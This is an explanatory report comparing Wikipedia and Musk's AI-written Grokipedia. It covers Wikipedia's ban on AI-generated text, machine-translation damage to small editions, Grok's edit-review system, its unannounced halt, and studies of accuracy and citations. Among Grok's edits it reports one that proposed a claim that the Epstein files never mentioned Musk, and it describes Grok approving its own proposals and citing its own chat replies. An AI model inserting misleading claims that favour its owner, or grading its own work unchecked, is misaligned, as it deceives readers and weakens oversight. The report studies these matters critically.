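Figures for 2025 and 2026 cover narrower groups. In Wiki Education's student programme, the share of text that Pangram flagged as AI-written rose until spring 2025. That autumn, the organisation began emailing anyone whose work was flagged. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) puts the latest share at just above 10%. Most of the flagged text was in drafts and exercises. Only 5% of participants in autumn 2025 had flagged text in live articles, while Wiki Education had expected 25% based on the earlier trend.

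The emails probably helped, but comparing the results with an extended trend line is a weak substitute for comparing them with a group that got no emails. Some students may also have learned to disguise AI text, and Wiki Education admits that it has no good way to measure what Pangram misses. Wiki Education has more reason to trust that the text Pangram flags is AI-written. Ross, who had chosen Pangram for Wiki Education, and three university researchers gave it student edits from 2015 up to ChatGPT's launch, without dates, and it rated all of them human-written.

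Editors also put a warning banner on pages they suspect of containing AI text. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, found 11,882 uses of it on English Wikipedia between October 2024 and September 2026. The average rose from about 194 a month before December 2025 to about 917 a month afterwards. The increase is a poor guide to how fast AI text is growing, because three people placed 70% of the banners and the total depends heavily on how busy they were. The 11,780 pages with a banner equal less than 0.2% of the edition's 7 million articles. That is surely too low an estimate of all AI text, since nobody has checked most articles for it.

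The rest of the web seems to have much more AI-written text than Wikipedia. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. In a July 2026 crawl, the Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on 35% of the pages published after ChatGPT's release. These studies used different detectors and definitions, and the only broad sample of new Wikipedia articles is two years older. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that Wikipedia has kept much of this text out.

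### From quick deletion to a ban

A few editors founded WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023. According to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, they noticed unnatural phrases in articles, got ChatGPT to produce similar ones, and used those phrases to find more. In its guide, the project now advises volunteers to start with a suspicious sentence, check whether its source supports it, and then look through the same editor's other recent additions.

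By 2025, editors had trouble removing AI-generated text as well as finding it. One reviewer quoted in *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". Deleting an article usually requires about a week of discussion. In the summer of 2025, editors adopted a rule that lets an administrator delete some AI-generated articles immediately. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the argument for the rule, which is that Wikipedia must be able to delete bogus content as quickly as people can produce it.

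The rule applies only to text with clear signs that nobody reviewed it, such as a chatbot's remarks to its user or references that cannot exist. A detector's score is not enough. The rule therefore probably covers few of the articles that Wiki Education found, since only 7% of those had invented sources.

On November 24, 2025, editors adopted a short guideline against using language models to write new articles "from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It did not cover paragraphs added to existing articles. The ban that followed on March 20, 2026 covers those too, because it forbids using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may accept a model's suggestions for basic corrections to their own writing, provided that the model adds no content of its own, and they may use one to translate articles (Boing Boing, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*,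 2026).

Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles* reports the vote as 40 to 2, while other outlets counted 44 to 2. The proposal's wording partly explains the wide margin. An administrator known as Chaotic Enby said in Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026) that most editors had long wanted a rule but had rejected earlier drafts as too vague or too rigid. Editors were also tired, and 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that more and more reports to administrators concerned language models.

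Other editions have adopted similar rules. German Wikipedia's rules are stricter, and heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that almost two-thirds of voters supported them. Ukrainian Wikipedia followed in May 2026. According to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026), its rules allow AI translation only by editors who know both languages and check the result carefully.

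### The case for letting editors use it

The best argument against a ban is that Wikipedia already had a rule that covered the problem, since any claim must be in the source it cites, whoever or whatever wrote it. If a chatbot's paragraph passes that test, removing it makes the encyclopedia worse. Wiki Education started from roughly this position and changed its mind after its month of checking. Some editors apparently still held it, because they stopped the deletion of several of the worst articles that Wiki Education had put up for deletion.

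Few people on either side want to exclude AI from the work entirely. Wiki Education followed seven classes whose students could use chatbots for research. In 87% of the 102 survey responses, students rated the tools helpful, for instance in finding sources or gaps in an article. These results are self-reported, and no student admitted to drafting text with AI. Brooks and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced Wikipedia editors all agreed that an AI drafting system would help them prepare to write. InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026) reports that Wales would let AI agents alert editors to news on niche subjects but not edit directly.

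The ban adds to the old rule by changing who has to do the checking. Previously, a volunteer who doubted a paragraph had to compare it with its sources before they could remove it with much confidence. Wiki Education now removes flagged text from live articles first, then asks the person who added it to quote the passage that supports each claim. If they can, the text may go back in. This seems sensible because such text takes far longer to verify than to produce.

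A ban also gives more weight to guesses about who used AI, and people guess badly. On a discussion page called *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience said he had been wrongly accused over an article he had mostly written, and that neither Wikipedia's arbitrators nor the Wikimedia Foundation gave him a remedy. Even if he is wrong about his own case, some editors will be wrongly accused. The new policy warns that some people naturally write like a language model and that style alone cannot justify sanctions (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

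Morgenstern and colleagues show how much the signs of AI writing depend on the setting. They compared the reasons editors gave for their banners with survey answers from 74 students in Vermont. The students suspected neutral text without opinions, while the editors suspected enthusiastic or promotional text. Each group was mostly noticing writing that was out of place in its own setting, so an enthusiastic human newcomer to Wikipedia could easily raise the same suspicion.

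The editors' explanations are also getting shorter. The typical written reason listed five features in January 2026 and two in August. By late summer, 30–45% of all banners gave only a link, usually to a noticeboard where editors discuss suspected AI use. Linking saves time, and the noticeboard may have better evidence than a list of suspicious phrases. But a newcomer who wants to know what was wrong with a sentence may have to search for the answer.

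### The summaries that the Foundation halted

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the software but leaves the articles to volunteers, had its own dispute with editors over AI text in June 2025. It planned a small trial of AI-written summaries in simpler language at the top of articles. Only readers who had installed a browser extension and opted in would see them, and each summary would carry an "unverified" label. Many editors objected almost immediately, and the Foundation paused the trial.

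The Foundation had a reasonable motive, since many readers want a short answer and were already getting one from Google. The editors' main worry was also reasonable. The summary would have been the first thing on the page and the only part no volunteer had written or checked, so a mistake in it would have damaged trust in everything below. The trial stopped too early to produce useful evidence on whether short summaries would have kept readers on Wikipedia.

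### Greenlandic Wikipedia

English Wikipedia has enough volunteers to argue about AI text and remove much of it, but Greenlandic Wikipedia had almost none. Kenneth Wehr, a German enthusiast for Greenland, took over its management around 2021 and began by deleting nearly everything, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). People who did not speak Greenlandic had filled the edition with machine translations. Eurac Research's *Greenland* describes grammatical errors, meaningless words and factual absurdities on pages that looked plausible to outsiders.

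Those outsiders included the contributors. Someone who can't read Greenlandic can't tell a good translation from a bad one, and adding an article in the language seems helpful to its speakers. On a large edition, a reader would soon complain about a bad translation. Few people could have corrected the Greenlandic text, and most of them weren't on the site.

Wikimedia's Language Committee agreed in 2025 to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. According to Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, it did so because only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, the edition had hardly grown in five years, and machine-made nonsense could misrepresent the language. The nonsense came first from experimental translation programs and later from AI tools such as Google Translate.

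Greenlandic Wikipedia never had more than a couple of editors who spoke the language, so AI did not drive them away. Greenlandic has about 60,000 speakers. At Benjamin Mako Hill's rough rate of one editor for every 5,000 readers, the edition would have had about 12 editors even if every speaker had read it. Better translation tools made it easy for outsiders to add more text than so few people could check.

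Other small editions have trouble similar to Greenlandic's. Volunteers working on four African languages told MIT Technology Review that uncorrected machine translations made up 40–60% of the articles in their editions, though these figures are guesses. The magazine's own audit of the edition in Inuktitut, a language related to Greenlandic and spoken in Canada, found machine-translated portions in more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences.

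Programs were generating Wikipedia articles long before chatbots. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) reports that programs generated over half the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and that one user generated more than a million in Egyptian Arabic. Older programs typically put facts from a database into fixed sentences. The results are dull, but a speaker of the language can check the grammar of thousands of articles by checking the sentence pattern once. Machine translation is harder to check because every line can contain a different mistake.

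### How the errors can return as training data

AI systems learn a language from large amounts of text, much of it from the web. Wikipedia is a small part of the text available in English, but it is sometimes the largest online source for a language with few speakers. A model trained on machine-translated articles in such a language may learn it partly from another program's mistakes. People then use the new model to translate more articles, which later models may learn from.

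Suppose that speakers of a language wrote 10,000 sentences of its small Wikipedia edition, that outsiders added 30,000 by machine, and that a third of those are wrong. A quarter of the whole edition is then wrong, and a model trained on it has no simple way to distinguish the wrong sentences from the correct ones. If these errors make the model's translations worse, and outsiders post those translations too, the share of wrong sentences grows. Closing the edition stops new additions but does not remove the old text from copies that companies have already downloaded.

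It is hard to say how much harm this has done, because companies rarely disclose how much they rely on a particular edition and can leave out one they know to be bad. *A New Benchmark for Kalaallisut-Danish Neural Machine Translation* (Kristensen-McLachlan and Nedergård, 2024) points out that researchers have also lacked good tests of translation quality for Greenlandic. Without them, a gradual decline would be difficult to detect.

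Developers can also avoid the loop if they have better text. The Greenlandic newspaper Sermitsiaq has published all its articles in Greenlandic and Danish since 1958, and it had a company build an AI translator for the two languages. Sermitsiaq's Masaana Egede told Polar Journal, in *Greenlandic AI translator inspires small languages around the world* (2024), that the tool worked well, and all the paper's translators kept their jobs. Egede has an interest in praising the tool, but the paper had staff who could read both languages and tell when the translator was wrong.

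## How Grokipedia is written and updated

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (now part of SpaceX), writes Grokipedia's articles and decides which corrections to accept. English Wikipedia forbids people to have a language model write its articles. Grokipedia had about 885,000 articles when it launched on October 27, 2025, and over 6 million by August 2026, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026), an investigation for the legal and policy site Lawfare. Most of that growth came in the first few months, whereas English Wikipedia took 25 years to reach about 7 million articles.

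Musk said he wanted to correct Wikipedia's bias. He had called it "Wokepedia" and accused it of extending the established media's propaganda. At a conference in September 2025, he explained that Grok would take a source such as a Wikipedia page, work out "what is true, partially true or false, or missing", and rewrite the page accordingly (Fortune, 2025). The day after the launch, he predicted in a post that Grokipedia would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy" (Tuquero, 2025).

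### What Grok copied and what it rewrote

Musk said that programmers had told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify, and delete" (Adair, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*). Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* reports that over half of the entries largely follow Wikipedia, some of them word for word. Grok heavily rewrote a smaller share, often on politically sensitive subjects.

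The copied pages typically carry a notice that they are adapted from Wikipedia under its CC BY-SA licence, as Built In's *Elon Musk Just Released His Own ‘Anti-Woke’ Wikipedia* notes. xAI's terms for the other articles allow reuse for research and non-commercial purposes, and allow commercial reuse only within the company's rules.

*What did Elon change?* (2025) compared the text of the two encyclopedias and found that much of Grokipedia is highly derivative of Wikipedia, even in articles without a Creative Commons notice. Whether the licence covers those articles depends on whether Grok took Wikipedia's wording or only its facts, which is hard to decide when a model has paraphrased the text sentence by sentence.

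Both studies describe Grokipedia in its first weeks. A million popular Wikipedia articles can't represent the roughly 5 million articles added to Grokipedia later, so the share copied from Wikipedia today could be quite different.

### From a suggestion to a decision

At launch, readers could not propose changes. The edit button only showed past edits, without naming who made them, according to an early news report by Graham Turner. Within weeks, xAI had added a way to suggest corrections. According to *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, a reader highlights a passage, clicks "Suggest Edit" and fills in a form summarising the change, with replacement text and sources if they have them.

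The suggestion then enters a queue and is labeled "in review". Grok approves or rejects it and gives a reason. If Grok approves the suggestion, it also makes the change, and the label becomes "implemented". Each article has a public log of its suggestions and their outcomes. In the first few months, half of all suggestions got a decision within about three minutes.

Having a model review every report is an advantage over Wikipedia, where a report can be neglected because no editor is interested in it. The false newspaper citation in the Haymarket article stayed up for nearly nineteen months after someone reported it.

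Grok also proposes edits itself. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) presents an analysis by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. The number of suggestions from Grok jumped in December 2025, and they soon made up more than three-quarters of the total. They seemed to draw on trending topics and daily news on X, Musk's social network. Grok reviewed all the suggestions, and accepted two-thirds of its own and 70% of those from people.

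Some of these rulings look sensible. After the American politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez refused an interview with a Fox News host, Grok proposed adding this to her article, then rejected the proposal because it would "dilute focus on notable events with transient social media engagement". Others look much worse. On January 31, 2026, a day after the US government released files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that mentioned Musk several times, Grok proposed adding a statement to Musk's article that the files had never mentioned him.

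Grok rejects a third of its own proposals, so its review does filter some out. But the review is a weak check on factual errors, because whatever caused an error in a proposal is likely to make Grok miss it in review.

### Who can see, contest and reverse a decision

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change an article | Almost anyone, usually without approval | Grok; logged-in readers can only suggest |
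| What the public can see | Every version of the page, and the account behind each edit | A log of suggestions, rulings and reasons |
| How to contest a ruling | Argue on the talk page, or go to other editors and administrators | Send Grok another suggestion |
| Who can reverse it | Any editor, within seconds | Grok, or the company |

The most important difference between Wikipedia and Grokipedia is probably how many people a critic can try to persuade. Some Wikipedia editors rejected Timothy Messer-Kruse's corrections to the Haymarket article, but others took up the question after he published his essay. On Grokipedia, his corrections might have been accepted in three minutes, but if Grok had rejected them, he could only have asked Grok again.

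In *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, Ryan McGrady (2025) sees Grokipedia as a return to an older kind of encyclopedia, in which the owner decides what goes in. Printed encyclopedias were also top-down, and many were good, but they had named editors with reputations to protect. With Grokipedia, outsiders can't tell how much Musk can influence Grok's decisions. McGrady told CJR that Grokipedia is "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project".

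### The halt of April 2026

In the summer of 2026 Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, noticed that some suggested edits had been "in review" for more than six weeks. She wondered whether Grok was avoiding controversial subjects, so she tried an uncontroversial one. SpaceX had first sold shares to the public on June 12, but Grokipedia's article on the company did not mention the sale. She suggested adding it and found that other readers had already suggested the same thing, some the day after the sale, but nothing had happened to any of these suggestions.

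DiResta and Ronald Robertson of Stanford then looked for a halt across the whole site. They wanted popular pages, where edits should be most frequent. Grokipedia publishes no ranking, but its search box returns the most-viewed pages with a given word in their titles. They searched for each of the 10,000 most common words in the titles of 5.9 million articles and collected over 300,000 pages. Of the pages they examined, 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, for a total of 225,496 suggested edits.

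None of these suggestions had a decision dated within the previous three months. Grok approved 12 suggestions for the ChatGPT article on April 24, the day they were submitted, but every later one was still pending. Weekly decisions across the sample fell to almost zero after April 25. Suggestions for a second-division football club's page were held up just like those for major politicians' pages, so the backlog wasn't limited to sensitive subjects.

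DiResta and Robertson could not tell from the log alone whether Grok was still changing articles without recording it, so they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24. The body text had not changed on any of them. Archived pages are not a random sample, but people tend to archive pages that matter to them, and an active encyclopedia would be expected to update those pages.

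Two accounts belonging to the system, "grok" and "Grok Editor", had made 57.8% of all the suggestions. That is less than the three-quarters the Tow Center reported, perhaps because Grok's accounts stopped making suggestions in stages between March and mid-April while people continued. People made the other 42.2%, or about 95,000 suggestions since the launch. Volunteers make roughly three times that many edits to Wikipedia in a day.

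DiResta and Robertson also argue that spam did not overwhelm the system. About 97% of submissions were labeled as factual updates, and Grok had approved 76.5% of those before the halt. The label is weak evidence, since a false claim can also be labeled that way. The approval rate is more convincing, and a fault in the log may have made it too low.

On March 14, Grok appears to have rewritten the encyclopedia on a large scale. The log ties each suggestion to the exact passage the reader highlighted, and many of those passages no longer existed after the rewrite. The software then changed old approvals to rejections, with the message "Highlighted section not found". In the article on the actress Prunella Scales, nine of the ten edits Grok had approved in the launch week now appeared as rejected, although their content seemed to be in the text. A public feed of all edits had already stopped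 working sometime between mid-January and early March.

The size of the backlog also suggests there was trouble before April 24. DiResta and Robertson counted 13,002 suggestions stuck in review, but people were submitting only about 216 a week after April, or about 3,000 over the roughly 14 weeks of the halt. Unless the weekly figure is too low, around 10,000 of the stuck suggestions were already waiting when decisions stopped.

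xAI gave no public explanation, as ThePrint's *Musk’s Grokipedia isn’t updating anymore. No edits since April, say researchers* (2026) reported. DiResta had not asked for one. In Klonick, DiResta and Patja (2026), in *Grokipedia’s Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta*, a podcast recorded the day after publication, she explained that the company had answered her last three emails with poop emojis. Grok itself did reply to someone on X that no edits had been accepted since April. DiResta suspected that it was only repeating her article.

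### The restart

Grok began checking some pages and processing suggestions again in late September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). Version 0.3 followed on September 30. IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) describes a new home page with featured articles, the most-read articles and the latest edits. The page of live edits has also returned and shows more edits at once. The articles looked much the same as before.

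The halt lasted about five months. Grokipedia was taking corrections again as of November 2026, though Adair still found many of its articles out of date that month. DiResta and Robertson had considered two explanations for the halt, that xAI had abandoned Grokipedia or that it was preparing a major revision. The restart makes abandonment look less likely, but a new home page and tighter line spacing also seem too minor to be the result of five months' work.

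### Grokipedia's readers

Similarweb estimated that Grokipedia had 6.7 million visits in June 2026, making it the 11,022nd most visited website in the world. Traffic had peaked the day after the launch and collapsed within two weeks. Beutler Ink's *Election day on the horizon for WMF union* reported that it then recovered to 6 to 8 million visits a month. Much of the recovery probably came through Google. Clicks from Google reportedly rose from almost none in November 2025 to about 3 million in January 2026, before Google ranked the site much lower in February. Traffic fell sharply again between August and September.

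Grokipedia got as many visits in all of June as Wikipedia gets in 75 minutes at the rate Similarweb estimated for March 2025.

Grokipedia's own counters suggest a far bigger audience. They recorded over 83 million views of the article on Barack Obama and 16 million of the one on Musk in roughly the site's first nine months. These numbers are hard to believe as counts of people, though DiResta and Robertson take them as a sign of significant readership. At 8 million visits a month, the top of Similarweb's recent range, the entire site would have had about 72 million visits in nine months, fewer than the views of the Obama article alone. Similarweb could be missing most of the audience, but it seems much more likely that programs loaded these pages repeatedly, given how many disguised bots the Wikimedia Foundation found in its own traffic.

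Grokipedia cannot have taken many readers directly from Wikipedia. Even if every visit to Grokipedia in June had replaced a visit to Wikipedia, Wikipedia would have lost less than 0.2% of its traffic at the 2025 rate. Some of those visitors surely came out of curiosity or went on to read Wikipedia as well. The 8% fall in page views reported by the Foundation also covers months before Grokipedia existed. Gildersleve said that AI tools in general, rather than Grokipedia, were consuming Wikipedia's content and audience, and the traffic figures since then support that view.

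### Chatbots that cite Grokipedia

Many people who never visit Grokipedia may still read its claims in AI answers. Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, put 13.6 million prompts to ChatGPT and found that more than 263,000 responses, about 2%, cited Grokipedia. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*, which quotes a January 2026 report in The Verge, gives 2.9 million, or about 21%, for English Wikipedia. Wikipedia was cited about eleven times as often, a remarkably small lead over a site three months old and far smaller than its lead in visits.

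A second Ahrefs analysis, from March 2026, found roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia and 25 million of Wikipedia across several AI systems, a ratio of about 1 to 70. ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode cited Grokipedia most, and Gemini, Copilot and AI Overviews cited it less. The difference between this ratio and January's does not show a decline, because the January analysis counted ChatGPT responses and the March one counted citations from many systems. Ahrefs, a marketing company, also chose the prompts, so neither ratio shows how often ordinary users encounter Grokipedia.

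AI systems seem to use Grokipedia mostly for obscure or very specific questions. This may be because it has long pages on subjects that other sites barely cover, but users are also least able to notice mistakes in answers to such questions. According to *Ai chatbots citing grokipedia*, OpenAI's defence is that ChatGPT shows its sources so that users can judge them. But the experiments on Google's results suggest that few people would open the link. Even those who opened it between April and September would have had no way to tell that the page had stopped changing.

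### Which faults belong to xAI

DiResta thinks the silence about the halt was a bigger problem than the halt itself, because other systems kept treating Grokipedia as current. The operator was at fault and could easily have avoided this with a notice on the home page. The broken log was also the operator's fault, since a company can keep a record that later rewrites can't alter, even when AI writes the text.

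xAI also chose to let only Grok make changes. By contrast, registered users can edit BaiduWiki, an encyclopedia in five languages that the Chinese company Baidu launched in January 2026. AI tools helped translate it from Baidu's Chinese encyclopedia. DiResta and Robertson think that an AI-assisted encyclopedia with people involved could cover notable people and events more broadly and deeply than existing ones. DiResta said that two-thirds of her own Grokipedia biography was good and far deeper than anything that would appear on Wikipedia, but she called the remaining third "insane".

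Other weaknesses would be harder to fix, even for a better operator. A model checking its own work tends to repeat its mistakes. Using a different model for the review would help to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Somebody also still has to notice what is wrong or missing. In DiResta and Robertson's sample, 13 people made 42.6% of the human suggestions, or nearly 40,000 edits, and the busiest submitted over 8,000 corrections to 4,000 pages. This is unpaid work, much like that of Wikipedia's volunteers. One frequent contributor complained on X in June that the queue had been stuck for more than 50 days, and could find out only that someone at xAI knew about the problem.

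A central system can also stop everywhere at once. Grok stopped updating articles on football clubs and presidents in the same week, whereas volunteers usually leave gradually, and leave some subjects before others. Grok could restart just as quickly, which a community that has broken up cannot do, but only xAI could restart it. If the Wikimedia Foundation stopped running Wikipedia, anyone could continue it from a copy, whereas a successor to Grokipedia would have to follow xAI's terms for the articles that the company presents as Grok's own.

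## Grokipedia and Wikipedia compared for accuracy, sources and political slant

Nobody appears to have published a fair test of whether Grokipedia or Wikipedia is more accurate. In such a test, experts would review an article from each on the same subject without knowing which was which. They would separate serious errors from minor ones and adjust the counts for length, because longer articles have more room for mistakes. Researchers have mostly used computers to compare features such as wording, sources and political tone across thousands of articles. A few journalists have looked for errors by hand.

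In 2005 the journal Nature sent experts 50 pairs of science articles, one from Wikipedia and one from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, without saying where each came from, and got 42 usable reviews back. The reviewers found 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per Wikipedia article and three per Britannica article. Only eight of the errors were serious, four in each encyclopedia. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026) calls this an informal study and reports that people were surprised to see Wikipedia do about as well as the professionals.

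Britannica demanded a retraction in March 2006. It objected that some reviewers had seen only excerpts, so they could mark as missing something that the full article included, and that some texts came from its yearbook or its student encyclopedia. It also complained that Nature had not checked the reviewers' claims, and had presented Wikipedia and Britannica as nearly equal when Wikipedia had a third more errors. Nature refused, replying that the reviewers did not know which encyclopedia they were reading, so their mistakes should have affected both equally. This answers the complaint about unchecked claims well, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about excerpts if Nature cut one encyclopedia's articles more than the other's.

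Grokipedia would be harder to test in this way. Some of its articles are so long that reviewers would almost have to work from excerpts, and many reviewers could guess from the style which text a language model wrote. The test would also need far more than 42 pairs, because eight serious errors in total are too few to show which encyclopedia makes more.

### How much Grok rewrote

The Cornell Tech study *What did Elon change?* covers 883,858 articles, nearly everything on Grokipedia at its launch. (One of its two authors is a part-time contractor for the Wikimedia Foundation's Wikimedia Enterprise, but did this work independently.) A program split the articles into short overlapping passages and scored how close in meaning they were to Wikipedia's, with 1 for identical passages. Articles with a notice crediting Wikipedia, 56% of the total, scored 0.90 on average, and articles without one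 scored 0.77. Some articles without a notice were also plain copies, such as one on an Indian power station that repeats Wikipedia's error "Commissioned on 1996".

Grok rewrote articles most heavily when they covered controversial topics or were already rated highly on Wikipedia. About 93% of the articles on Wikipedia's list of controversial topics had no notice, compared with 44% of all articles. Articles in Wikipedia's highest quality class were also much more likely than short, basic articles to have no notice.

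Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, compared 17,790 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles with their Grokipedia counterparts. Grokipedia's versions fell into two distinct groups, one very close to Wikipedia and one far from it. Trinity College Dublin announced that the study was later published in PNAS. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026), in *Epistemic Substitution*, report that the published version puts about a third of the articles in the close group and two-thirds in the other, rewritten group. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, likewise conclude that Grokipedia largely copies, rewrites or paraphrases Wikipedia's material.

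A copied article is as accurate as Wikipedia was on the day Grok copied it, so including many copies would make the two encyclopedias look similarly accurate. Testing only rewritten articles would compare Grok with some of Wikipedia's best work. A fair test would have to report results for the two kinds separately.

Grokipedia's articles are usually longer than Wikipedia's, averaging 7,662 words against 6,280 in the pairs that Yasseri and Mohammadi studied. They are also harder to read. A standard formula based on word and sentence length rates them at 14.5 years of American schooling, compared with 10.7 for Wikipedia's.

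It is less clear how much Grokipedia has changed since its launch. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) report that 1,394 articles on politicians shrank from an average of about 15,500 words to 6,500 between Grokipedia's first two versions. Mehdizadeh and colleagues followed 69 articles from November 2025 to September 2026 and found almost no change in their typical length. The two samples cover different subjects, and the researchers may have counted words differently. Even so, findings from the first weeks may no longer hold for every kind of article.

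### What each encyclopedia cites

Wikipedia's volunteers keep a list called Perennial Sources, which records their verdicts on 880 websites whose reliability they have often debated. The Cornell study used this list to compare the two encyclopedias' citations. It also used scores from 0 to 1 that other researchers had made by combining several ratings of news sites.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
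| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for articles without a notice on Grokipedia | 0.9% | 11.7% |
| Citations to sites with an outside score of 0.6 or more | 27.4% | 21.3% |

The ninefold rise in articles with a blacklisted source looks worse than the rise in citations to such sources. Blacklisted sites make up nearly four times as large a share of citations on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, but still only about 0.1%. Grokipedia also has almost twice as many citations overall, and an article with more citations is more likely to include a blacklisted source. Together, these two differences would account for most of the ninefold rise. Grokipedia's 42 citations to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and 34 to the conspiracy site InfoWars are also a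 tiny part of its total, though Wikipedia had no citations to either site.

Grokipedia has fewer citations than Wikipedia on the most heavily edited subjects. Mehdizadeh and colleagues compared articles on 1,000 of these subjects in September 2026 and found an average of 258 citations per article on Grokipedia and 337 on Wikipedia. This is consistent with the Cornell study. Grok adds about 21 citations per 1,000 words to almost every article, whereas volunteers have spent years adding sources to the most disputed ones. Grokipedia therefore still cites more than Wikipedia in ordinary articles.

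Mehdizadeh and colleagues then used a language model to sort all of these almost 600,000 citations by type of source. News made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's. Academic works made up about 27% of Wikipedia's and 10% of Grokipedia's. The share of citations going to charities and think tanks was 2.7 times as high in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia, and the share going to posts by private individuals was 4.9 times as high. Grokipedia's share of academic citations was lower in every subject area. The gap was widest in history and society (14% against Wikipedia's 36%) and narrower in science and technology (25% against 35%).

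The Cornell study appears to contradict this because it classified websites, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the work cited. It counted 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites and only two among Wikipedia's. But when a Wikipedia editor cites a scholarly biography of Stalin through a scan on the Internet Archive, the source is academic even though the website is a general library. About 10% of Wikipedia's citations in the later study link to books on the Internet Archive or Google Books, and others name a book without any link. Classifying the work itself suits this question better, although it depends on a model's labels. A second model gave the same label in 82% of cases in a test sample, and people often disagreed with each other about the rest.

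Grok also cites itself. At launch, Grokipedia contained 1,050 links to conversations with the Grok chatbot that users had shared on X. In one, a user had asked for "some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. Grok's reply, which warned that some of its material was speculative, became the source for a sentence in Verhofstadt's article. By September 2026, 29 of the 1,000 articles that Mehdizadeh and colleagues examined cited Grokipedia itself, 269 times in all. These numbers are small, but a reader who follows such a link to check a claim finds no source other than Grok.

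### Whether a weak source means a false claim

One fair objection to judging Grokipedia by the Perennial Sources list is that Wikipedia's own editors write it. In 2020, for example, they stopped rating Fox News as a reliable source on politics. If the list underrates conservative outlets, an encyclopedia that set out to cite more of them would get an unfairly low score.

The outside scores partly answer this, because they also show that Grokipedia has a smaller share of good sources than Wikipedia. But the gap is smaller, with Grokipedia's share 22% lower by the outside scores and 39% lower by the editors' list. The two measures cover different sites and use different cutoffs for a good source, so the difference doesn't prove that the editors are biased, but their tastes could explain some of the larger gap. Neither measure covers most citations. The three verdicts in the table apply to only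 about 16% of Wikipedia's citations and 13% of Grokipedia's.

The other part of the objection is clearly right: a claim with a weak source can still be true. Tuquero (2025), in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, gives an example. Grok had copied Wikipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist and added that her father died in May 2021, citing a 2017 list of the best Canadian indie rock songs. The list cannot support the claim, but PolitiFact did not say that the claim was false.

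Some of Grokipedia's errors come from weak sources. Steven Pruitt, who has made more edits to English Wikipedia than anyone else, found that Grokipedia still listed him in a job he had left more than a year before. Harrison, in *Nine Based Takes on Grokipedia*, traces the error to Pruitt's LinkedIn profile, which Pruitt admits he rarely updates. Even Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who has become one of its best-known critics, attributes several of Grokipedia's inaccuracies to bad sources. He argues in *Grokipedia* that Grok lacks the judgment to doubt a source that conflicts with others.

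Source ratings also miss a fault that may be more common. When Wiki Education checked AI-written text on Wikipedia, it found mostly real, relevant-looking references that did not support the sentences citing them. Source scores are therefore decent evidence of how carefully Grok chooses its sources, but not of how often it is wrong.

### The errors people have counted

PolitiFact reviewed Grokipedia articles on subjects such as science, music and economics. Where they differed from Wikipedia, the new material often had no source, had a source that didn't support it, or was misleading or opinionated. Text copied from Wikipedia sometimes had problems too. For example, the article on "Monday" matched 96% of Wikipedia's text but left out all 22 of its references. PolitiFact did not choose the articles at random or give an error rate.

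It also wrongly faulted Grokipedia for saying that the physics prize is traditionally the first presented at the Nobel ceremony, an error corrected in December 2025. Reviewers who know they are reading Grokipedia and expect it to be unreliable can easily see a mistake where there is none. Nature's method would have spread such errors over both encyclopedias.

Readers can spot some errors without expert knowledge. Chappell (2025), reporting for NPR, found that Grokipedia's article on Wikipedia gave two different counts of Wikipedia's English articles in October 2025, more than 7 million in one place and over 6.8 million further down.

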